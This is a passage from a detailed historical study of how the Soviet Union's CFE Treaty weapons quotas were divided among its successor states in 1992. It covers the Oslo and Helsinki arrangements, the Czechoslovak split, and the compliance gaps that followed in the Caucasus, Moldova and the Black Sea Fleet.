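Two protocols, and part of a third, divided equipment that the main table does not show separately. A joint declaration dealt with naval aircraft. Only Russia and Ukraine received quotas for the coastal defence forces and naval infantry, the units at the centre of the 1991 dispute.

| Force and location | Tanks | Armoured combat vehicles | Artillery |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
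| Coastal defence in Russia | 542 | 488 | 686 |
| Coastal defence in Ukraine | 271 | 484 | 160 |
| Naval infantry in Russia | 120 | 488 | 186 |
| Naval infantry in Ukraine | 0 | 265 | 48 |
| Total | 933 | 1,725 | 1,080 |

The totals match the Soviet figures of June 1991. The Romanian copy lists 49 artillery pieces for Ukraine's naval infantry instead of 48, but that would make the total one higher than the Soviet figure, so 48 is almost certainly right.

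These quotas counted towards the main ones. The eight states promised to observe the Soviet statement of 1991, under which every naval tank reduced the number available to the other forces. If Russia used its whole naval allowance of 662 tanks, its other forces could have 5,738. In Ukraine, 271 naval tanks would leave 3,809 for the other forces.

The protocol sets the naval limits by territory and does not settle who owned the equipment. Russia and Ukraine were still disputing the Black Sea Fleet, and this wording probably let them agree on the numbers first. The protocol also has a separate allotment of armoured carriers for the missile troops in Russia, Ukraine and Belarus.

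The main aircraft quota did not cover naval combat aircraft based permanently on land, which the treaty's members had limited in a separate declaration. At Tashkent, the successor states agreed that Russia could have up to 300 of these aircraft and Ukraine up to 100. Including them, Russia could have 3,750 combat aircraft in the treaty area and Ukraine 1,190. The naval limits were only politically binding, unlike the quotas in the main table.

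The states also divided a quota of 100 Mi-24K and Mi-24R helicopters. These versions of a Soviet attack helicopter were equipped for reconnaissance, directing artillery fire, or taking chemical, biological and radiological samples, and did not count as attack helicopters under the treaty. Russia received 50, Ukraine 18, Belarus 16, and Armenia, Azerbaijan, Georgia and Moldova 4 each. Belarus received almost as many as Ukraine, although its attack helicopter quota was a quarter the size of Ukraine's.

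The quota for bridge-layers contains a mistake. A bridge-layer is an armoured vehicle that carries a folding bridge, which an advancing army needs to get its tanks across rivers and ditches. The protocol repeats the Soviet Union's limit of 462 in active units but assigns a total of 472: 233 to Russia, 144 to Ukraine, 64 to Belarus, 8 each to Armenia, Azerbaijan and Georgia, and 7 to Moldova.

The Romanian copy has the same eight numbers, so the extra ten are not a typing error on the website that carries the English text. Unlike the English text, it omits Poland from the list of countries where Russia was responsible for the former Soviet forces. It also omits a "not" from Article 2, so that, read literally, the eight states exceed the Soviet quota. These differences suggest that the two texts were translated separately, in which case the bridge-layer error was probably already in the Russian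 text.

The most likely explanation is that someone wrote 233 for Russia instead of 223. Dividing 462 bridge-layers in proportion to each state's tank quota gives about 143 for Ukraine, 63 for Belarus, 8 for each Caucasus state and 7 for Moldova. Each of these differs from the protocol's figure by at most one. Russia's proportional share is about 225, and changing its figure to 223 would make the protocol's total exactly 462.

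The error did not give Russia a clear right to ten more bridge-layers. Article 2 of the agreement keeps the successor states' combined total within the Soviet limit, and the other states in the Eastern group had already taken the remaining 278 of the group's 740.

### Russian and Ukrainian verdicts

In July 1992 the Russian parliament's research centre concluded that the division did not harm Russia's security. It noted that Russia had one and a half to two times as much armour and artillery as Ukraine, and about three times as many aircraft and attack helicopters. The signed quotas support this comparison, except that Russia's advantage in armoured combat vehicles was slightly greater, at nearly 2.3 to 1.

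The analysts also counted the equipment in Asian Russia, which the treaty did not limit. They wrote that, with this equipment included, the agreement "creates no imbalances that endanger Russian interests". They were recommending ratification, so they had reason to be reassuring, but their argument is sound, though limited.

The analysts were less happy about Russia's position in Europe as a whole. They estimated that the Soviet Union had owned 50 to 60 percent of all the weapons there and that Russia would have about 15 percent. The estimate for Russia is roughly right for tanks and artillery, where its share under the treaty's ceilings was 16 percent, but Russia had about 25 percent of the permitted combat aircraft. The analysts concluded that Russia needed reliable allies, above all Ukraine and Belarus, because those two had about 45 percent of the former Soviet quota. That figure fits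 the tanks but is too high for the other categories.

The successor states had not agreed who would pay for the reductions. The analysts expected Russia to carry the whole financial and technical burden, which they said could "hardly be called fair".

The table printed with their study contains errors. It gives the Soviet quota as 13,300 tanks, lists Ukraine's 280 active flank tanks as if they included 400 in storage, and shows stored armoured vehicles in Moldova and the Caucasus, where the protocol allows none. The last error comes from copying the limits on infantry fighting vehicles and heavily armed vehicles into the storage row.

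The two Ukrainian officers who had accused Moscow of selfishness wrote in June that the delegations had found "an acceptable agreement", and they did not complain about Ukraine's final numbers. This is fairly strong evidence that the Ukrainian military was satisfied, because the officers spent most of their article attacking Russia's earlier proposals and would have had reason to protest if they thought Ukraine had lost.

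SIPRI notes that the flank limits now cut through Russian and Ukrainian territory, and that both countries came to resent the restrictions on moving troops and equipment within their own borders.

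## The rules attached to the shares and their acceptance at Oslo, June to November 1992

The shares signed at Tashkent added up to the whole Soviet quota, so one state's share could later grow only if another's shrank. The eight states agreed on rules for changing the shares, for troops still abroad and for inspections. The treaty's other 21 members also had to accept the division, since they had insisted in January on an arrangement acceptable to everyone.

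### Changing a share

Under a protocol to the *Agreement on the Principles and Procedures for the Implementation of the Treaty*, a state that wants to raise its entitlement must notify the other successor states. Those with an interest in the matter have 14 days to state their position. If they disagree, the state seeking the increase must call consultations within 21 days of the last reply. It may raise its entitlement only if all the interested parties agree and the increase breaks none of the treaty's limits.

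Suppose Georgia had wanted 250 tanks instead of 220. Because of the flank ceiling, another state with land in the zone would have had to give up 30 active tanks. Even if Ukraine had offered them, Armenia or Azerbaijan could have objected that Georgia was upsetting the balance in the Caucasus. The protocol provides for consultations but not for a vote or an arbiter, so if the talks failed, Georgia's quota would have stayed at 220. If they succeeded, Georgia would still have had to give every treaty member 90 days' notice.

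The protocol does not define an "interested" party. Presumably any of the eight could have declared an interest, which gave each something close to a veto. This protected the small states, because Russia could not outvote them, but it also made it hard for them to get more tanks.

Under the protocol, a state also kept any quota it did not use. If Ukraine could afford only 3,000 tanks, it would still have the right to 4,080, and Russia could not claim the other 1,080. Most of these rules came from the Budapest Agreement of 1990, under which the Soviet Union had needed its allies' consent to increase its quotas, whereas Russia now needed the consent of former Soviet republics.

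### Troops abroad and missile carriers

As with the forces in the Baltic states, Russia was responsible for those in Germany and Poland until they returned home, unless their equipment went to another successor state. Some state was therefore always responsible for a withdrawn tank. If Ukraine had received a tank from Germany, for example, it would have had to fit it into its own quota or add it to the equipment it would scrap.

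The eight states applied a different rule to the armoured personnel carriers of the Strategic Rocket Forces, of which the Soviet Union had been allowed 1,701 outside the treaty's main limits. At Tashkent, Russia received 700 of this allowance, Belarus 585 and Ukraine 416. As missile sites in Belarus and Ukraine closed, a proportional part of each state's share was to pass to Russia. If half of the sites in Ukraine had closed, Russia would have gained 208 of Ukraine's 416.

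This was the only part of the division that changed without a new agreement. It also fitted the nuclear deal reached at Lisbon eight days later, since Russia was to be the only successor state left with nuclear missiles to guard.

### Inspections and withdrawal

Under the treaty, each state has a "passive" quota of inspections it must accept, based on how many "objects of verification" (mainly military units and storage sites) it has declared. For the first 120 days after entry into force, when inspectors would check the starting data, the eight states promised to accept, in total, at least as many inspections as the Soviet Union would have had to. The agreement did not divide these inspections among the eight.

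Any of the eight states could ask Belarus, the agreement's depositary, to call consultations about a problem, and these had to begin within 15 days. A state could leave the agreement on 90 days' notice without giving a reason. A state leaving the CFE Treaty had to give 150 days' notice and explain which extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests.

On paper, a state could quit the Tashkent Agreement and remain in the treaty, but it would have gained little. The entitlement it had notified to all the treaty's members would have stayed in force, and the state could not have raised it without a matching cut by another member of the Eastern group, which had no unused allowance. A state that left the treaty automatically left the Tashkent Agreement too, but the eight states did not decide what would then happen to its share.

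### How the other 21 members accepted the division

The treaty's members met at Oslo on 5 June 1992, three weeks after the signing at Tashkent. Eight states had taken the Soviet Union's place, bringing the membership to 29. Their delegates in the Joint Consultative Group had drafted the text in Vienna, according to FAS's *The Second Crisis*, part of the US official history of the treaty.

Under Article XXII, the treaty enters into force ten days after every state named in its preamble has deposited its ratification with the Dutch government. The preamble named the Soviet Union, which could no longer ratify, so the treaty, if read literally, could never enter into force.

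Amending the treaty to name the eight successor states instead of the Soviet Union was the obvious remedy, but under Article XX every member would have had to approve the amendment, which would then have gone through the same ratification procedure as the treaty. The eighteen states that had deposited their ratifications by 1 June would have had to start again, and any parliament could have used the opportunity to reopen negotiations over the numbers. The members had agreed in January to avoid this.

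The states parties agreed on how to read the treaty's existing words. In the *Final Document of the Extraordinary Conference of the States Parties* (1992), the preamble "shall be understood to read" as a list that includes the eight successors and omits the Soviet Union. The states parties used the same phrase for the other references to the Soviet Union or its territory. They also declared that these understandings, together with 29 ratifications, would meet the requirements for the treaty's entry into force.

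The document was formally an interpretation, so it needed no ratification of its own. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Final Document of the Extraordinary Conference of the States Parties* records that it took effect on the day it was signed. The document's fifth paragraph states that it "in no way alters the rights and obligations" in the treaty.

That was largely true for the 21 older members, which had the same ceilings as before and the same equipment to destroy. It was less true for the Eastern group, which Article II defined as the signatories of the 1955 Treaty of Warsaw. That treaty was no longer in force, and Armenia, for example, had never signed it as a state. The Oslo text mentions both difficulties and then lists the group's new members. The list effectively amended Article II, but all 29 governments had signed the text, so none had much reason to object.

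The 21 older members did not join the Tashkent Agreement. They "note" it and add that nine of its twelve articles, its four protocols and its joint declaration contain "necessary confirmations and information". They leave Articles 7, 8 and 9 off this list.

Article 7 covers consultations among the eight, which concerned only them. Article 8 allows withdrawal, and Article 9 preserves the parties' sovereign rights, including those based on their declarations of independence. The Final Document doesn't explain why it omits these articles. The most likely reason is that endorsing Article 8 might have suggested that a state could abandon the division and stay in the treaty, while endorsing Article 9 might have given a government an excuse to ignore its quota.

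Article VII of the treaty holds each state to the limits it has notified, which made the quotas binding towards the other 21 states. The eight sent their notifications before the Oslo conference. Once Ukraine had notified a limit of 4,080 tanks, Turkey or Norway could hold it to that number without being a party to the Tashkent Agreement.

Bartholomew had described this mechanism to the US Senate in November 1991. Without it, the members would probably have had to write eight sets of numbers into the treaty.

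### An allowance that multiplied

Replacing the Soviet Union with eight successor states did enlarge one right. Article XII allows each state to hold up to 1,000 infantry fighting vehicles in its internal security forces without counting them towards its limits, so the total exemption could have risen from 1,000 vehicles to 8,000.

At Oslo the members promised not to increase their security forces' holdings of these vehicles above the November 1990 number. As an exception, states that had few could go up to 100 vehicles, or to 5 percent of their entitlement for armoured combat vehicles if that was higher. Five percent was about 252 vehicles for Ukraine but only 11 for Armenia, so the figure of 100 applied to Armenia.

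That exception was generous for a war zone. The Tashkent protocol allowed Armenia's army only 135 infantry fighting vehicles and heavily armed vehicles, but its internal security forces could have another 100 that did not count toward the limit. The members treated the promise as a political commitment and agreed to make settling Article XII properly their first priority once the treaty was in force.

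### Borders of districts that no longer existed

The treaty's zones followed the borders of Soviet military districts, which the new states were free to abolish, merge or rename. The Oslo text keeps the old lines by referring to the map that the Soviet government had supplied in 1990, so such changes did not move the treaty's limits. The flank zone, for instance, includes "the portion of the former Odessa Military District" in Ukraine.

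This divided Ukraine into three zones. The treaty already limited the Kiev district to 2,250 tanks, including those in storage, and Ukraine could have up to 680 in its part of the flank zone. To use its whole quota of 4,080, it had to keep at least 1,150 tanks in the former Carpathian district, in the west of the country. By the same calculation, it had to keep at least 2,200 armoured combat vehicles and 1,650 artillery pieces there.

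These limits made sense in 1990, when NATO wanted to thin out the Soviet forces facing it. In 1992 they pushed Ukrainian tanks towards Poland and Hungary, although the Ukrainian officers who had described the bargaining were worried about Russia. But new zones would have required new ceilings, and Turkey and Norway did not want to reopen the limits on the flanks.

In this passage, the online copy of the *Final Document of the Extraordinary Conference of the States Parties* mistakenly lists Canada, Poland and Portugal as part of the flank zone, though Canada has no territory in Europe. The British government's official text, from the FCDO, omits all three and is clearly correct.

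### A minimum for the eight together

The Tashkent Agreement set how much equipment each successor state could keep, but it included no table of reduction liabilities, the amounts each state had to destroy. Article 4 let the states transfer surplus equipment to one another and share the sites where they would scrap it.

The treaty's usual formula could not be applied to Belarus. It subtracts a state's entitlement from its declared holdings, but the Soviet Union had made a single declaration for all its territory in November 1990, so Belarus had no separate figure.

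The members therefore set a minimum for the eight as a whole. In Article 5 of the Tashkent Agreement, the successors had confirmed that the Soviet data of 1990 remained valid. Under the Oslo rule, states that have jointly confirmed such data must have liabilities that add up to at least the joint holdings minus the sum of their entitlements. With L for a state's liability, H for the Soviet holdings and E for a state's entitlement, the rule for each category is:

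L₁ + L₂ + … + L₈ ≥ H − (E₁ + E₂ + … + E₈)

The entitlements add up to the old Soviet ones, so the right-hand side equals the old Soviet liability in each category, such as 7,575 for tanks.

The rule mattered most for equipment that no state would admit to owning. For example, if three states together inherited 1,200 tanks and were entitled to keep 200, 200 and 500, the joint formula would require them to destroy 300. Suppose 150 tanks disappeared through theft, war or transfers elsewhere before the states declared their holdings, and they reported 100, 250 and 700. If each state subtracted its entitlement from its own declared holdings, they would destroy 0, 50 and 200 tanks, or 250 in all. Under the Oslo rule they would still have to destroy 300.

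The rule doesn't specify which of the three states must take on the other 50 tanks. None of them breaks its own limit by refusing, and each can argue that the missing tanks were another state's responsibility. The members had protected the Soviet total without making any individual government responsible for a shortfall, and this became a problem when the successor states declared their liabilities.

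The treaty did at least restrict later changes. If one state lowered its liability, another in the same group had to raise its own or declare more equipment within its entitlement.

Russia and Ukraine took over the Soviet promises of June 1991 about naval equipment at Tashkent, and these came on top of the minimum. Russia could still carry out half of its part beyond the Urals, but Ukraine, which has no land there, had to make all its naval reductions inside the treaty area. Russia alone took on the separate political pledge about equipment already in the east.

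The eight states also inherited the Soviet Union's share of the Joint Consultative Group's running costs as a "collective responsibility", and the members did not divide this share either.

### The Russian debate and the rush to ratify

In mid-June, 11 of the 29 members, including all eight Soviet successor states, had still not deposited their ratifications. The Helsinki summit was due on 9 and 10 July.

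Ukraine's parliament was the second in the CIS to ratify. Borys Tarasyuk, a Ukrainian foreign ministry official, said in early July that the country would eliminate about 5,000 pieces of equipment and still be Europe's second military power after Russia, according to a broadcast that JPRS transcribed.

Russia's parliament took up the treaty on 8 July, the day before the summit. Opponents there and in the press argued that Russia was disarming itself and losing its military power. Grigoriy Berdennikov, a deputy foreign minister, dismissed these arguments as emotional. He said Russia could still have half as many aircraft as all of NATO after the division, and about 40 percent as many tanks. He was right about aircraft, but Russia's tank quota was 32 percent of NATO's ceiling.

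Berdennikov also argued that Russia could not afford the alternative, a new arms race. His more immediate concern was that Russia's authority would have suffered badly if Yeltsin had arrived in Helsinki without Russia having ratified the treaty. He said nearly everyone else had already done so.

Valery Mironov, the deputy defence minister, told the deputies that the army would scrap its oldest weapons first, and he asked for more money to do it. The translated report of his speech gives the number of weapons Russia may keep as 280,600, which must be a slip for about 28,600, since Russia's five quotas add up to 28,635. He said this was over 2.5 times as many as any other European country had. But Russia's total was slightly less than twice Ukraine's, which was 14,590. He may have been comparing Russia only with the larger Western countries.

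The Russian parliament ratified both the treaty and the Tashkent Agreement. Its resolution also urged the government to speed up talks with the other successor states on reduction quotas, inspections and the division of costs. Parliament therefore accepted a duty to destroy weapons before the states had agreed how many each would destroy or who would pay.

### Provisional application and entry into force

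Belarus, Armenia and Kazakhstan were still not going to ratify in time. Belarus's parliament was in recess, and the other two were not ready. FAS's *The Last Crisis* reports that the other 26 states held more than 90 percent of the equipment limited by the treaty, yet under its rules a single missing ratification could keep it from entering into force. Hansen, the American negotiator, recalled that "near panic struck."

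Hansen proposed that the members apply the whole treaty provisionally. The 1990 treaty had a protocol for applying a few provisions early, but nobody had planned to apply all of it that way. American government lawyers rejected the idea, and Hansen won after what he remembered as "a bit of a screaming match." The president and senior senators then approved it, and the negotiators in Vienna spent about ten days persuading the other governments.

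All 29 members signed the *Provisional Application of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1992) at Helsinki on 10 July. It applied every provision of the treaty for 120 days from 17 July. The members called this an "improvement" to the treaty because Article XVI lets the Joint Consultative Group agree on improvements without an amendment. That article covers only minor administrative or technical matters, and applying a whole treaty before it was in force went well beyond them, but unanimity mattered more than a perfect legal fit, as it had at Oslo.

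*Europe arms treaty comes into force* (Bellamy, 1992) reported the start of provisional application as if it were the formal entry into force. This made little practical difference, because the members agreed to count the treaty's deadlines from 17 July even after it had formally entered into force, so a government could not gain time by ratifying late. States had until 17 November 1993 to complete a quarter of their reductions, until 17 November 1994 to complete 60 percent, and until 17 November 1995 to finish.

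Russia deposited its ratification on 3 September, nearly two months after its parliament had voted. Armenia followed on 12 October, and Belarus and Kazakhstan on 30 October. The treaty entered into force ten days later, on 9 November 1992, five days before the provisional period was due to end.

The depositary's list of parties in the Dutch Treaty Database gives 19 November 1990 as the date of signature for all eight successors, although none of them was a party at the Paris ceremony. This follows from the January decision to treat them as original parties.

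### The division of Czechoslovakia

Less than two months later, on 1 January 1993, another treaty member, Czechoslovakia, split into the Czech Republic and Slovakia. The two governments divided its treaty rights and duties in Prague on 12 January. The Czech and Slovak governments' agreement (1993) follows the Tashkent Agreement closely and copies some of its wording. Either state needs the other's consent to increase its share, and the other has 14 days to answer. If one state reduces its share, the other does not gain the right to increase its own.

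The two governments used a ratio of two to one throughout, with small adjustments for rounding:

| Category | Czechoslovakia's entitlement | Czech Republic | Slovakia |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Battle tanks | 1,435 | 957 | 478 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 2,050 | 1,367 | 683 |
| Artillery | 1,150 | 767 | 383 |
| Combat aircraft | 345 | 230 | 115 |
| Attack helicopters | 75 | 50 | 25 |

Rašek and Gavlas (2013) explain in *Rozdělení armády* that the ratio was that of the Czech population to the Slovak. In Prague, the Czechs and Slovaks did not negotiate a separate share for each type of weapon, whereas at Tashkent Russia's share had ranged from 49 percent of the tanks to 67 percent of the aircraft.

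The ratio was fairly favorable to Slovakia, which received a third of the weapons quota but had only 27.9 percent of the army's personnel on its territory in October 1992. The two countries also divided their troop limit, a political commitment that the treaty's members had made at Helsinki, into 93,333 for the Czech Republic and 46,667 for Slovakia.

Unlike the Soviet successors, the Czech and Slovak governments also divided the equipment they had to destroy. The Czech Republic took on at least 846 tanks, 1,149 armoured combat vehicles, 969 artillery pieces and 5 aircraft, and Slovakia took on 423, 574, 485 and 2 respectively. It would therefore have been clear which government was responsible for any shortfall.

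The treaty does not count weapons awaiting export, and Czechoslovakia had 500 such tanks. This was a possible loophole, so any that the Czech Republic and Slovakia failed to export by the end of 1993 were to be added to their reduction liabilities. The two states also had separate inspection quotas, with eight for the Czech Republic and three for Slovakia in the first phase of reductions.

The agreement contains a small arithmetical error, like the one in the bridge-layer figures at Tashkent. It gives Czechoslovakia's share of the Joint Consultative Group's costs as 2.24 percent but divides it into 1.56 and 0.78, which total 2.34. The later text in HMSO's *Document of the States Parties to the Treaty* (1994) has the correct total.

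This division went more easily because only two states had to agree instead of eight, and they were not at war with each other or with anyone else. Czechoslovakia also lay entirely in the central part of the treaty area, outside the flank zone, so no internal line restricted where its successors could put their tanks. They also had the Tashkent and Oslo texts as a model.

Rašek and Gavlas add reasons from inside the army. Its officers had served in mixed units, had a federal outlook and neither pushed for the breakup nor tried to stop it. Soldiers could choose which state's army to serve in, and most stayed where they were. In a survey before the split, 85 percent of the Slovak professional soldiers serving in the Czech lands chose the Czech army. They also credit civilian control, NATO's understanding attitude and the neutrality of neighbouring states.

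The new Slovak army lacked professional soldiers in 91 specialties, and the old army had distributed its weapons according to a plan that suited neither new state. But the two states had no serious dispute over the treaty quotas.

On 5 February 1993, the other members accepted the division at a conference in Vienna that the Czech and Slovak governments had requested, according to the *Joint Extraordinary Conference Relating to the Treaty* (1993). They followed the Oslo method again by noting the agreement between the two states, listing the passages they would now understand differently, and declaring that no rights or obligations had changed.

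Twenty-seven of the 30 members signed that day. The document could take effect only when all had signed, and Georgia did not sign until 6 July. Formal acceptance therefore took five months, although nobody had objected to the numbers.

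## Carrying out the division, 1992 to 1997

The eight Soviet successor states had never agreed how many tanks each of them would destroy. On 15 December 1992, five weeks after the CFE Treaty entered into force, its members exchanged data on their forces. The successors' declared reduction liabilities totalled 1,789 fewer tanks and 819 fewer armoured combat vehicles than the Soviet Union's.

### The gap in the declared liabilities

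*Reduction Years* gives the difference in each category, and the successor states' own totals can be calculated from those differences. The table leaves out the extra reductions that Moscow promised in 1991 for naval equipment.

| Category | Soviet liability | Successors' declared total, December 1992 | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Battle tanks | 7,575 | 5,786 | −1,789 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 9,890 | 9,071 | −819 |
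| Artillery | 763 | 831 | +68 |
| Combat aircraft | 1,461 | 1,862 | +401 |
| Attack helicopters | 0 | 115 | +115 |

Splitting a quota would be expected to produce surpluses like those in the last three rows. Suppose two states may keep 50 helicopters each, and one has 80 while the other has 15. Together they are below their joint limit of 100, but the state with 80 still has to scrap 30. Splitting a quota can raise the total liability but can't lower it, as long as the states declare everything they inherited. So at least 1,789 tanks from the Soviet data of 1990 were missing from the successors' figures.

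The extra aircraft did not make up for the missing tanks, because the Oslo rule set a separate minimum for each category.

By November 1994, after two years of talks in the Joint Consultative Group, the tank gap had shrunk to 539, but the gap in armoured combat vehicles had grown to 1,394. According to the US official history, the shortfall decreased. This is true of tanks and of the combined total, which fell from 2,608 to 1,933, but the history does not explain why the armoured vehicle gap grew.

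Part of the trouble was administrative, since Russia had an office with years of practice in treaty paperwork and the other successor states had nothing comparable. War was a bigger obstacle to an accurate count. In the Caucasus and Moldova, no government claimed the equipment that irregular forces had taken or fighting had wrecked, or the vehicles fit only for scrap that departing Russian troops had left behind.

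States could also legally reduce their liabilities by marking equipment for export, since the treaty does not count equipment awaiting export. ACDA's *Adherence to and Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (1997), the US arms control agency's report on events in 1995, found that five states, including Russia, had marked more equipment for export than was normal before the treaty. *CFE Compliance Report Issued; Treaty Adaptation Talks Continue*, Boese's summary of the June 1998 US compliance report, states that Ukraine's export stock grew from nothing in 1992 to over 700 items in 1997. Belarus put almost 300 tanks in this category in 1996 and then exchanged nearly 150 of them for tanks in active units, which suggests that it was holding them as a reserve rather than for sale.

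The gap never closed. By ACDA's count, when the reduction period ended in November 1995, the eight states had destroyed or converted almost 2,800 fewer items than their collective obligation required. This figure is not strictly comparable with the earlier ones, because it measures completed reductions rather than declared liabilities. In 1998 the US government put the gap in declarations at about 2,100 items. The US State Department's *Compliance with the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (2011) still lists the collective obligation as unfulfilled.

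### Wrecks and battle losses in the Caucasus

As the Russian army left parts of the Caucasus, it handed equipment to the new states. Much of it was old or stripped of parts, and the new governments rejected several hundred tanks, armoured vehicles and guns. According to another chapter of the official history, FAS's *Accounting for TLE Among the Successor States* (TLE is treaty-limited equipment), Russia reported the equipment as transferred to Armenia. Armenia reported different numbers and implied that it would neither account for the unusable items nor destroy them. The Joint Consultative Group discussed the mismatch but could not resolve it.

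A single broken tank shows how the gap arose. The Soviet Union had declared it in 1990, so it was part of the joint liability. Russia then removed it from its own holdings, but Armenia never added it. The tank might still be in a depot outside Yerevan, but no state had to scrap it because it was no longer in any state's declared holdings.

Armenia and Azerbaijan also wanted equipment lost in the war over Nagorno-Karabakh to count toward their required reductions, but the treaty did not allow this. For example, a state that inherited 300 tanks and could keep 220 would have to destroy 80. If it lost 80 in battle, it would be at its limit but would still have to destroy another 80 under the treaty's procedures, leaving it with 140. It could later buy replacements up to 220, but a government at war was unlikely to scrap working tanks on those terms.

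The rule was meant to stop states from hiding tanks and reporting them as battle losses. Inspectors could not visit the front, so a state could have claimed any number of losses.

Armenia provided almost no data when the treaty first applied in July 1992 and submitted its lists only in January 1993. Azerbaijan's first data were incomplete and inaccurate, though it admitted an American inspection team in November 1992. Neither state declared a reduction liability in the first two years, even though both reported more equipment than their Tashkent quotas allowed. Georgia's government was fighting for survival in a civil war.

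According to FAS, the Joint Consultative Group found Armenia, Azerbaijan and Georgia out of compliance at the end of the third year. ACDA names Armenia and Azerbaijan, but not Georgia, among the states that failed to finish their reductions.

The history on the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) site also says that the Tashkent Agreement authorised Armenia to have 258 tanks, 641 armoured combat vehicles, 357 artillery pieces and 7 helicopters. The agreement's own figures are 220, 220, 285 and 50, and a table elsewhere in the history matches them for ground equipment. The first set is probably what Armenia had, or what Russia recorded as handed over. The best clue is the helicopter figure, because a spokesman for Armenia's foreign ministry says in Asbarez's *Azerbaijan Violates Treaty* that Armenia declared 7 helicopters.

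The history seems to confuse quotas with holdings for Belarus too. FAS's *Cost of TLE Reductions* says Belarus received 3,457 tanks at Tashkent, nearly twice its quota of 1,800.

If the Armenian figures are holdings, Armenia should have declared a reduction liability of 38 tanks, 421 armoured vehicles and 72 artillery pieces, a total of 531 items. Boese reports that Azerbaijan acknowledged receiving weapons from Russia and Ukraine that implied reductions of at least 1,000 items. Together, the two undeclared liabilities would explain most of the gap remaining in 1994.

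### Azerbaijan's excess and Russia's deliveries to Armenia

When the limits took effect in November 1995, Azerbaijan exceeded them by 738 items, and Armenia exceeded its limit in one category by 33. The Armenian foreign ministry, which was not a neutral source, read Azerbaijan's 1997 data as showing that it was still 403 items over (50 tanks, 337 armoured vehicles and 16 artillery pieces). By December 1997, the excess was 316 by Azerbaijan's own figures. Its government maintained that it would not begin "disarmament" until the Karabakh conflict was settled, and it stopped notifying other members of large changes in its units' equipment.

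On these figures Azerbaijan was much the worse offender. In February 1997, however, it emerged that Armenia's figures were incomplete.

General Lev Rokhlin, chair of the defence committee in the Duma, Russia's lower house of parliament, accused the former defence minister Pavel Grachev of sending Armenia 84 T-72 tanks and 50 infantry fighting vehicles without authorisation. Aman Tuleyev, the Russian minister for relations with the CIS, backed him and said no government agency had received any money for the weapons, worth an estimated 271 billion rubles. The Jamestown Foundation's *Officials Say Russian Armor Illegally Transferred to Armenia* also reports that Armenia's foreign ministry rejected the charge and that the Russian ambassador in Yerevan said arms sent to Armenia were for the Russian forces based there. In that case, they would have counted as Russia's under the treaty.

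The denials ended in March, when a new defence minister, Igor Rodionov, confirmed that the ministry had delivered the tanks and vehicles between 1994 and 1996 without government clearance, and the chief military prosecutor opened proceedings (the Jamestown Foundation's *Unlawful Russian Armor Deliveries to Armenia Confirmed*). In April the Duma passed an advisory resolution that the Jamestown Foundation called toothless. The 1998 American compliance report added 116 artillery pieces to the list, bringing the total to 250 items that neither country had reported.

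The 84 tanks alone equalled 38 percent of Armenia's quota. With secret deliveries on this scale, the identical ceilings for Armenia and Azerbaijan were a poor guide to the real balance between them. The US government considered the successor states' violations militarily insignificant for NATO, but the State Department conceded that the unreported weapons and Azerbaijan's excess might matter a good deal to Armenia and Azerbaijan.

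Armenia later said it had eliminated its surplus, though it had not used the treaty's verifiable procedures. Azerbaijan accused Armenia of keeping undeclared weapons in Nagorno-Karabakh, which Azerbaijan did not control. Armenia did not count the equipment of the Armenian forces there, and was still not counting it in 2020, according to USC Dornsife (2020).

### Moldova and the weapons outside anyone's control

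Moldova had a quota of 210 tanks but did not control all of its own territory. Separatists ran Transnistria, in the east of the country, and Russian troops remained there. Wallner (1997), in *The Implementation of Conventional Arms Control Agreements*, notes that Russia had not obtained Moldova's consent, which the treaty requires. In October 1994 Moldova and Russia signed an agreement on the withdrawal that Moldova had demanded at Tashkent, but it was still not in force in May 1996.

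A tank in Transnistria counted against Russia's quota as long as Russian troops held it. If they gave it to the separatists, Russia could stop counting it. Moldova had no reason to count the separatists' tanks, because doing so would have used up its own small quota on weapons aimed at its government.

By the end of 2001, Russia had withdrawn or destroyed all the treaty-limited equipment it declared in Moldova. But in October 2009, according to the U.S. State Department, Moldova's ambassador was still asking for the removal of treaty-limited equipment "transferred to the Transnistrian regime". The department does not say how much equipment the separatists had, and it certifies Moldova itself as compliant.

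The treaty's members never found a way to count such weapons. In the *Final Document of the First Conference to Review the Operation* (1996), they expressed concern about equipment "unaccounted for and uncontrolled within the Treaty" and called for political solutions "as soon as possible". They referred the matter to the Joint Consultative Group but did not say which government should be responsible for weapons in a breakaway region. In May 1997 the US Senate required an annual report on uncontrolled equipment held by secessionist or paramilitary groups, according to the Arms Control Association's *CFE 'Flank' Accord Enters into Force; Senate Warns Russia on Deployments*.

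A formula would have been hard to write. If the members had counted the weapons against the quota of the country where they were, they would have punished governments for losing a civil war. To count them against Russia's quota, the members would have needed proof that Russia had handed them over, and inspectors could not get in to check.

### The Black Sea Fleet

The fleet was based mainly in Crimea, in Ukraine, but most of its officers and sailors were Russian. The treaty limited the equipment of two land units in the fleet, the 126th coastal defence division and the 810th marine brigade, but not the fleet's ships. The Jamestown Foundation's *Ukraine Complying with CFE* calls these units the last Russian land forces in Ukraine.

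FAS gives their equipment in 1995 as follows:

| Unit | Tanks | Armoured combat vehicles | Artillery |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Coastal defence division | 175 | 450 | 72 |
| Naval infantry brigade | 50 | 218 | 45 |
| Total | 225 | 668 | 117 |

ACDA counted 227 tanks, 666 armoured combat vehicles and 117 artillery pieces under joint Russian and Ukrainian command. Both counts come to 1,010 items, so two vehicles were probably classified differently. The Tashkent protocols had allowed coastal defence forces in Ukraine 271 tanks and naval infantry there none, so the tank total fit the plan but the brigade's 50 tanks did not.

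At Tashkent, Russia and Ukraine had taken over the Soviet promise of naval reductions without settling who owned the division and the brigade. In June 1993 Presidents Yeltsin and Kravchuk agreed to split the fleet in half, starting that September and finishing in 1996. The deal collapsed almost at once. Russian naval officers objected to handing over anything, and Ukrainian commanders did not want to give up land at the bases. The two governments reached further agreements in September 1993, April 1994, November 1995 and February 1996. Two months after the last one, Grachev stopped the split because of a quarrel over where Russia's part of the fleet would be based.

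Neither country destroyed any of the two units' equipment while this went on. Ukraine could hardly send crews to destroy equipment at a base under a Russian commander. Russia had little reason to destroy tanks that might turn out to be Ukraine's, or to weaken its position in Crimea during the talks. Nichol (1995) reported for the US Congress, in *Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty*, that Ukraine had already missed the 60 percent target for naval equipment by December 1994. Both countries were in breach at the final deadline in November 1995.

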